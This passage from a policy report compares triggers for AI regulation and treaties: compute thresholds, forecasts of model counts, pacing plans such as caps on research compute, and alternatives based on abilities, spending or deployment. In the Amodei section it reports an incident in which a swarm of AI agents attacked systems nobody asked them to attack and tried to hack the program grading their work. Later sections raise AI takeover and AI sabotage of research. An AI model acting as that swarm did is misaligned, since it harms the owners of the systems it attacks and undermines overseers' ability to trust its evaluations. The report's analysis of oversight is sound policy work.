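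New York first wrote its own definition, which also covered distilled models (those trained on the outputs of a larger model) and applied only where compute had cost at least $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. A distilled model can have much of a larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute, so a treaty that copied the final text would miss some capable models that New York's first draft tried to cover.

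Illinois has since passed a similar law and is the first of the three states to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. This requirement brings its law closest to what Scholefield and colleagues propose. Congress could still override all three states' laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in the House would block state AI laws for three years and add a federal definition of a frontier model.

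### Counting when someone modifies a model

Companies constantly adapt models that others have trained, so the law has to say when the result counts as a new model with a new responsible company. Under EU rules, it does when the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't know the original figure and the model already counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

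The EU's threshold of one third of the original training compute is high. Someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B could use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching it, about 130 times MIRI's limit for post-training. For Grok 4, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10^26, which is more than California's threshold for a whole model. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, usually while using about 1% of the original computation. The EU rule spares thousands of small companies from filing reports, but in a treaty it would let a state make an existing model much more capable without notifying anybody.

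The original developer has to count more compute. A recital that guides interpretation of the AI Act includes compute used before release for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out much of the compute used to generate data. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer the two calculation methods already described, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

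### How many models cross each line

A filter is useful only while regulators can handle the number of models it catches. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number up to 2028 using Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two quite different estimates. They allocated 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Because the size of the largest run was uncertain, they let it take anywhere from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

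The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

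Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this supports it less strongly than a test on new data would. The database misses less prominent models, so the medians are probably a little low. On the other hand, the counts include some models outside the EU's rules, such as those released only in China.

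When the forecast appeared in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. In October, the Carnegie Endowment still reported only "a few" above the higher line, which fits the lower part of the forecast range for 2025. The count for 2026 is less clear. Epoch AI's figure of about 30 by the start of 2027 is also a projection. KPMG wrote in August that only a few companies and models might meet the states' combined tests of compute and revenue, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models stayed at or below 10^26. The number of models above that line may well be below the median forecast of 24, unless undisclosed runs make up the difference.

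If growth in the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has slowed, regulators have less paperwork than Kumar and Manning feared, but the threshold may be missing more of the most capable models.

### A fixed line or a moving one

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. With the threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it is about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A steady caseload suits a regulator with a fixed staff. The moving threshold also fits the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track any particular level of ability.

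But a threshold tied to the largest training runs rises whether or not the models below it are safe. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would reach 5 × 10^26 after one year. To keep catching models of the same ability, it would instead have to fall by two-thirds a year, based on the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use.

| Rule for the threshold | At the start | After two years | After four years |
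| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Moves with the largest run | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| Keeps ability constant | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

After four years, the two moving thresholds differ by a factor of about 50,000. Which one makes sense depends on the danger that worries the regulator. If it is the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold should track the largest training run. If a certain level of skill in, say, designing pathogens is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall, and it will soon cover far more developers. Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower the threshold, and growing evidence that models of a given size are harmless, or better defences against misuse, as reasons to raise it.

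They recommend considering a change at least every couple of months. The Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new act of parliament, and the American order left updates to the Secretary of Commerce. Commenting on California's plans, LawAI, a legal research group, warned that updating mechanisms tend to drop out of bills unless someone champions them. Rival states would find frequent changes even harder, since they would have to negotiate each revision unless they gave the power to a technical body. An automatic formula that set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would avoid the negotiation, but everyone would need to know how large that run was. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, but it should be 5 × 10^26 if somebody has secretly completed a run of 5 × 10^27.

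### From domestic law to a treaty

The laws show that officials can define a threshold as a number of operations and publish a method for counting them. New York's switch to California's wording also suggests that governments with different starting points can agree on a common threshold.

They offer much less evidence on whether the reported numbers are true. Developers calculate their own totals, and the notification system depends on their honesty. A company that cheats risks a fine, a lawsuit and employees who talk to the press. A government hiding a military project from a rival would have far less to fear from any of these. The EU's heaviest sanction, exclusion from its market, deters companies that want to sell there, but it would not deter a state laboratory that never releases its models. Erben and colleagues discuss stronger checks, including protection for whistleblowers and monitoring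 of large clusters. A treaty would need these far more than the EU does, especially if it were meant to make rivals warn each other before large training runs.

These laws also have not shown that a regulator can stop a dangerous project. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, New York's law has yet to take effect, and the American order only required reporting. A new president revoked that order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued, so any government negotiating with Washington would have reason to question whether American commitments will last.

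## The case for limiting the share of computing spent on AI research

A ceiling or a reporting threshold applies to one training run at a time. During 2026 many people inside the AI companies came to favour limiting how fast AI improves instead, an approach they call pacing. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of ability, in one country or worldwide.

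Between large training runs, researchers and AI agents at AI companies improve models by testing ideas in many smaller experiments, generating training data and running existing models to write code. Each of these jobs may stay below any training-compute threshold. In 90 days, a site the size of Colossus 2 could carry out 45 separate runs of 10^26 FLOP, none of which would exceed California's threshold.

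Delaying only the training runs also creates a "software overhang", as Lifland (2026) calls it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Researchers keep finding better methods while they wait for permission to train, and the next approved run can use all of them at once, so ability jumps. A rival may also steal the methods during the wait. MIRI's draft treaty addresses this by restricting the research itself. Limiting the computing available for research would slow the work without making any particular idea illegal.

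### Amodei's three steps

Pacing became prominent in September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. First, progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

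His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Banking has a precedent in government supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles to some of this, so governments would have to help.
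3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He puts anything like a treaty third in his list of steps, though he does not insist on taking them in order. Lifland and colleagues would also start with American limits, which they argue would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research, so the US can go slower without losing its advantage.

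### What Anthropic does and what it only proposes

On 30 November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to make a risk assessment each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

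Anthropic has already acted on parts of this. It committed to embedded evaluators in September, and they have begun work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. The company has also delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the parameters better and work on alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work.

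The law and any joint limits among companies are only proposals. Anthropic's own measures are voluntary, and none of those just listed caps the computing it spends on research. Experiments can continue while pre-training is delayed, so a delay alone could add to the overhang that Lifland describes.

The waiting period may also achieve less than Amodei hopes. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Lifland works. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results depend on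 the forecasting model's assumptions, but both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

### How OpenAI, others and the White House responded

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably within days of the September essay. In December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also counted OpenAI among the companies that want to pace. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might shift computing from research to serving customers, and adds that a cynic would expect this from a company better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, doubts that recursive self-improvement will happen as feared, but his argument also leads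 towards more computing for products and less for research.

Public support has not stopped the race. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

Karpf objects to letting the industry decide its own speed. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf would not trust him with so much power. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a floor and should leave companies liable for harm, but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too.

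The US government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed at the end of September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX at the meeting. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such controls and audits might catch a dangerous project, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

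### Accounts in GPU-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, presents the most concrete plan for limiting research computing. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then move chips from capabilities research, which makes models more able, to other uses. The accounts would be in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

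Each company would log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log entry would show the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it would show the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent and estimate how much capacity was idle. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

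The company might publish the split every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly sampled projects outside capabilities research. An independent auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to somewhere with real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

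They illustrate the plan with an invented company:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities total (first two rows)** | **66%** | **20%** |

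About 70% of the computing taken from capabilities work goes to paying customers, which makes the plan easier for a company to accept than a ban on training. The plan also allows very large models. A company that devoted 20% of a site like Colossus 2 to a single training run could reach 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

### How much a cap would slow progress

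In the version of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI-driven progress, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put something more durable in place, such as MIRI's treaty.

Capping research at a fixed percentage of a company's computing delays the growth of research computing by a limited amount, because the company keeps buying chips. A cut from 66% to 20% reduces research computing by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry, research computing returns to its old level after about ten months. It then grows as fast as before, staying ten months behind where it would have been without the cap. With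 a 15% cap, the lag is a little over a year, close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. To slow growth for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chips.

The effect on research also depends on how much computing matters compared with labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

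**speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If labour stayed the same, cutting research computing from 66% to 20% of the total would slow progress to about 58% of its former speed. But AI agents now do part of the labour, and the computing they use for capabilities work counts towards the cap. If agents did all the labour and their numbers fell in proportion to research computing, progress would slow to 30% of its former speed. So the cap should slow research more as AI takes over more of the work, which is also when supporters of pacing most want it slowed.

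METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50%, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing. If he is right, a cap on computing would be very effective. If METR's estimate is closer, the choice of models researchers may use matters more, and a waiting period looks better.

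In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), posted under the usernames elifland and romeo, Lifland and Dean judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period helps more in the long run. They designed the cap, so they have a stake in the answer, but they say they may change their minds.

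*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises a different doubt, using an economic model to compare taking computing for safety research from capabilities research with taking it from customers. In the scenario where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Dean and Larsen's illustration instead gives customers most of the computing it frees. Gan's percentages are weak evidence against a cap because they depend heavily on how fast safety research is assumed to reduce risk, which nobody has measured. But they suggest that where the freed computing goes deserves as much attention as the size of the cut.

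### The line between capabilities and safety

Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that improves abilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Counting such work against the cap gives companies a reason to drop it, while exempting it gives them a reason to describe as much of their research as possible that way. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside the capabilities category can advance abilities much, but somebody still has to judge whether each project could.

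People dispute how to count the FLOP in a training run. An auditor of research computing also has to decide what the computing was for, and the same job can serve two purposes. Leicht thinks input limits such as a cap on research computing have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he finds them fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

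### Cheating and access to records

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about computing left out of the accounts and capabilities work labelled as something else. Both could happen without an outright lie, since managers with a target to meet may resolve every doubtful case in their own favour. With additional auditing, they argue, the error could be kept to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% under a 20% cap might really be using 26%, almost a third more than allowed. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

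Rules that target something other than research computing run into the same problem. Lifland points out that to enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to know that no chip inside the company is running the new model for research, and that the company isn't getting the same help from another firm's model. Even a requirement to monitor AI agents fails if a company can run some of them on hidden chips. He therefore expects nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips to need verified accounts of how computing is used.

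Under a treaty, those accounts would have to satisfy a rival government. An American company may let an auditor bound by contract, or an embedded evaluator, read a log of its code, datasets and experiments. A Chinese inspector with the same log could see most of the company's research programme. Technical checks on the chips could avoid this if they could replace the log. A company's accounts also would not cover a secret government laboratory.

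A common percentage would also preserve any gap in computing between the parties. By Parrack's figure, the US would keep about nine times as much research computing as China if both countries accepted a 20% cap. If they instead agreed on equal amounts of research computing and China used its full 20%, American companies would have to cut their share to about 2%.

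## The case against compute, and the other possible triggers

Ceilings, reporting thresholds and caps on research computing all depend on counting computation. Critics think this is the wrong thing to count, because the number of operations used to train a model is too weak an indicator of what the model can do or how much harm it could cause. Most of them write about domestic law, where a regulator can demand a company's records. Their alternatives often look weaker in a treaty, where one government has to check on another.

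### Hooker: compute predicts risk poorly

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led the research arm of the AI company Cohere at the time.

Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. The gains came from better data, better training methods and new model designs.

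The Falcon example somewhat overstates the problem, because thresholds count operations rather than parameters. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Meta's model, but Meta used about four times as much training text (15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion), so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train. A compute threshold set between the two would still have covered only the worse model.

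Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold. Known harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, appear in models far below either threshold, so the thresholds must target dangers that have not yet appeared. She wants governments to name those dangers so scientists can check whether they are likely to emerge at that scale. Scientists often can't tell at present. Skill at writing code has risen fairly predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not, and researchers often fit their scaling laws to fewer than 100 models.

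A FLOP count also doesn't reflect precautions. If two developers use the same compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models get the same rating. And a product may pass each request through several models that are each under the threshold but more capable together than any one alone.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a ranking. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, using an index that combines compute with tests of general performance and of specific dangers, such as skill in biology. The EU also defines the risk of poverty relatively, as an income below 60% of the median. However, regulators can rank only the models they know about. If a state hid its strongest models, weaker ones would fill the top places and the ranking would look complete.

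### Ball: a measure for a passing need

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, thinks compute thresholds had a sensible but temporary use. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls the 2023 US executive order a plausible first draft. Its basic purpose was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government about their safety plans. Thresholds were "fine for that contingent and transitory need", but he doubts that they suit rules that impose real costs or have to last.

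He gives his reasons in an earlier post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow even if growth brings more rules. AI developers, by contrast, already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Regulators then have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, which Ball thinks already test their models seriously, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would keep a reporting rule for the largest runs and otherwise rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards.

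Part of this argument is weaker when applied to a treaty. Ball sees little value in a rule that covers only the largest companies because he trusts them to test their models. The US and Chinese governments do not trust each other's largest developers to do so, and each would still learn something it wants to know from a treaty that covered only those companies.

### What critics added in 2025 and 2026

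Later critics focused on changes in how developers use compute. Caputo (2025) argued that the era of progress through ever-larger pre-training might be ending, with serious consequences for any regulation built on it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It was probably GPT-4o with extra training, which likely used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pre-training. That training, together with longer reasoning before each answer, raised the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 48% to 77% and on hard competition maths from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

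Epoch AI thinks regulators can no longer rely on adjusting the threshold every so often, because the kinds of computation that matter keep changing. Such adjustments could account for steady improvements in methods if developers kept training models in the same way. But developers now train separate "reward models", for example, to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The usual count leaves these out, even though they strongly affect the result.

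Computation after training causes a related problem, because a model below the threshold might match one above it if it uses more computation on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if regulators added this computation to the total, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend partly on how it was used. A company could then comply with the rule when running a model for one customer and break it when running the same model for another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies this criticism to treaties, and lists fine-tuning and distillation as further gaps.

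Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that any legal definition of training compute would have to answer. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training? If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, does the new model count because of where its design came from? Do the models it later helps design count too? This last case was hypothetical in 2025, but it is close to how leading companies work now.

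Ball and Ramakrishnan say these questions have so many possible answers that American states could easily choose different ones. Two rival governments would have the same trouble, and each would favour the answers that suited its own developers.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Maldonado notes that the law may treat two equally capable models differently because one developer trained more efficiently. A threshold meant for a handful of models is also on course to cover more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

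### Measured abilities

Under a capability trigger, a rule applies once a model is found capable of something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act has such a trigger alongside its compute threshold. Officials can classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks", so the Act may still cover a distilled model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out.

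Under a treaty, states would agree on a list of abilities, a test for each, and the score that triggers the rule. National safety institutes or a joint team would run the tests. They would have to keep the questions secret from developers, who could otherwise prepare a model for them, and still convince every government that the tests were fair.

The results would also have to persuade a government that did not want to believe them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Luca Righetti to start from evidence that almost nobody could dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Researchers would then work backwards to tests that are practical to run but still convincing.

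Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. The public still relies heavily on the companies' own research to learn about these dangers, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less. To avoid this, a treaty would have to make testing compulsory, and it would then need some other trigger to decide which models to test.

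### The developer's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the organisation rather than the model. Their sample law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The threshold could instead be based on compute spending. A covered developer would have duties across all its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether these should be as light as public reporting or as heavy as the supervision of nuclear plants.

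This removes the need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models, including unfinished and unreleased ones. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a poorly guarded research secret, a saboteur on the staff, or hundreds of small models working together.

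The $1 billion spending threshold is fairly high. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million in chip rental at the price and utilisation used earlier, so a developer could complete seven in a year and still have $125 million for salaries and everything else before reaching the threshold. But a spending test, unlike California's revenue test, covers a laboratory that sells nothing.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms involved, such splitting would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to developers far behind the leaders. They think entity rules would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for what those rules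 would miss.

A treaty could name the organisations it covers, including state laboratories, and add new ones as their spending grew. But a foreign government can't audit a defence budget, and the same programme costs different amounts in countries with different wages and electricity prices. Spending would be a poor trigger for the secret projects that treaty partners would fear most, though it would work well for companies that publish accounts.

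### Deployment and use

A rule can instead apply when a developer releases a model, when the model reaches a certain number of users, or when someone uses it for a particular purpose. States could prohibit some uses, as MIRI's proposed first step would do for AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A foreign government can try a public product itself, but it may not learn of a secret military use until after it has caused damage.

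A release trigger also takes effect late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that companies often use new models for their own AI research before the public sees them. A release trigger would not cover this period, and a developer that feared the rule could extend it by delaying release.

Use-based rules can also be expensive for harmless businesses. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs or to services such as loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

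The US government already intervenes at release, without a published threshold. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how the government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Officials with this much discretion can respond to dangers that a preset formula would miss. However, a treaty partner couldn't tell whether they were applying any standard, or whether it was the same for American and foreign models.

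### Named research

A treaty could also ban particular lines of research, as MIRI's draft would. In principle, such a ban would act earliest, before anyone has used the method in a large training run. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that lawmakers would struggle to describe dangerous algorithms before anyone had found them, and that a description precise enough to enforce might tell a foreign adversary what to build.

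A vaguer description would cover ordinary work. MIRI would instead use a list of permitted methods for the training runs it monitors. This avoids publishing the dangerous methods, but developers would have to ask permission for every useful new idea. In both cases, a foreign inspector would have to recognise the method in someone else's code.

### Automation of AI research

Some recent proposals would apply limits when AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. At the UN General Assembly in September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US and China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways to verify them.

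A trigger based on automated AI research needs a definition of automation. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell true self-improvement from routine AI development, since programmers everywhere now use AI. A rule against any AI help would immediately cover the whole industry. Regulators could instead measure how much of a research budget is spent on computing rather than staff, or how researchers divide their time. But companies would supply those numbers and could change them by redefining jobs.

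One option from Lifland and colleagues uses a date, so nobody has to measure automation. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic now waits 14 days. The rule would also delay when AI systems could sabotage that research or shape their successors to suit themselves. A date is easier to agree on than a degree of automation, though the treaty would have to specify whether a little extra training restarts the waiting period. A foreign government would also need to know which model was running on the developer's chips.

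### The triggers compared

The first, third and fifth tests in the table are close to the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Trigger | Known before training | Checkable by a foreign government | Hard to game | Close to the actual risk | Cheap for harmless developers | Stable over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
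| Training compute | Yes | Partly, through chips and power use | Fairly, if the counting rules are tight | Loosely | Yes, if the threshold is high | No |
| Measured abilities | No | Only with access to the model | No, a developer can avoid tests or train a model to fail them | Yes, if the tests are good | No, unless something else selects the models | Fairly, though tests wear out |
| Developer's spending | Yes | For public companies, but hardly for state projects | Fairly, for companies | Loosely | Yes | More than compute |
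| Deployment or use | No | For public products only | No, a developer can keep a model in-house | Yes for misuse, no for loss of control during development | Often not | Partly, as new uses keep appearing |
| Named research | Yes, if the method is already known | Hardly | No, code is easy to hide | Depends on the list | Yes, if the list is narrow | No |
| Automated AI research | Partly, from how the developer already works | Only from inside the developer | Not very | Yes for runaway progress, no for most misuse | Yes, for those outside AI research | Unclear |

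Compute never gets a "yes" for closeness to risk, which is the critics' main point. Its advantage in a treaty is in the second column. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that training compute has a direct technical link to hardware. An outsider has some chance of finding chips, buildings and power lines, while a test score, a budget or a research method can stay inside one organisation. This advantage lasts only as long as dangerous models need a lot of hardware.

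### Two models, seven rules

Suppose a university group trains a model on genetic and protein sequences with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model turns out to be good at making viruses more dangerous. The run would take about 200 H100s for 90 days, which would cost around $750,000 to rent. Meanwhile, a company that spends billions of dollars a year trains a general model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as was used for Grok 4.

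| Rule | Does it catch the biology model? | Does it catch the general model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes, before training |
| Compute above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data | Yes, before training | No, but the general threshold does |
| Measured abilities | Yes, if testers examine it and look for this skill | Yes, if it passes any of the tests |
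| Spending above $1 billion a year | No | Yes, before training |
| Release or number of users | Perhaps at release, but too few people use it to reach a user threshold | Yes at release, but not during internal use |
| Named research | Only if the list includes this kind of biology | Only if the company uses a listed method |
| Automated AI research | No | Yes, if it helps to build its successor |

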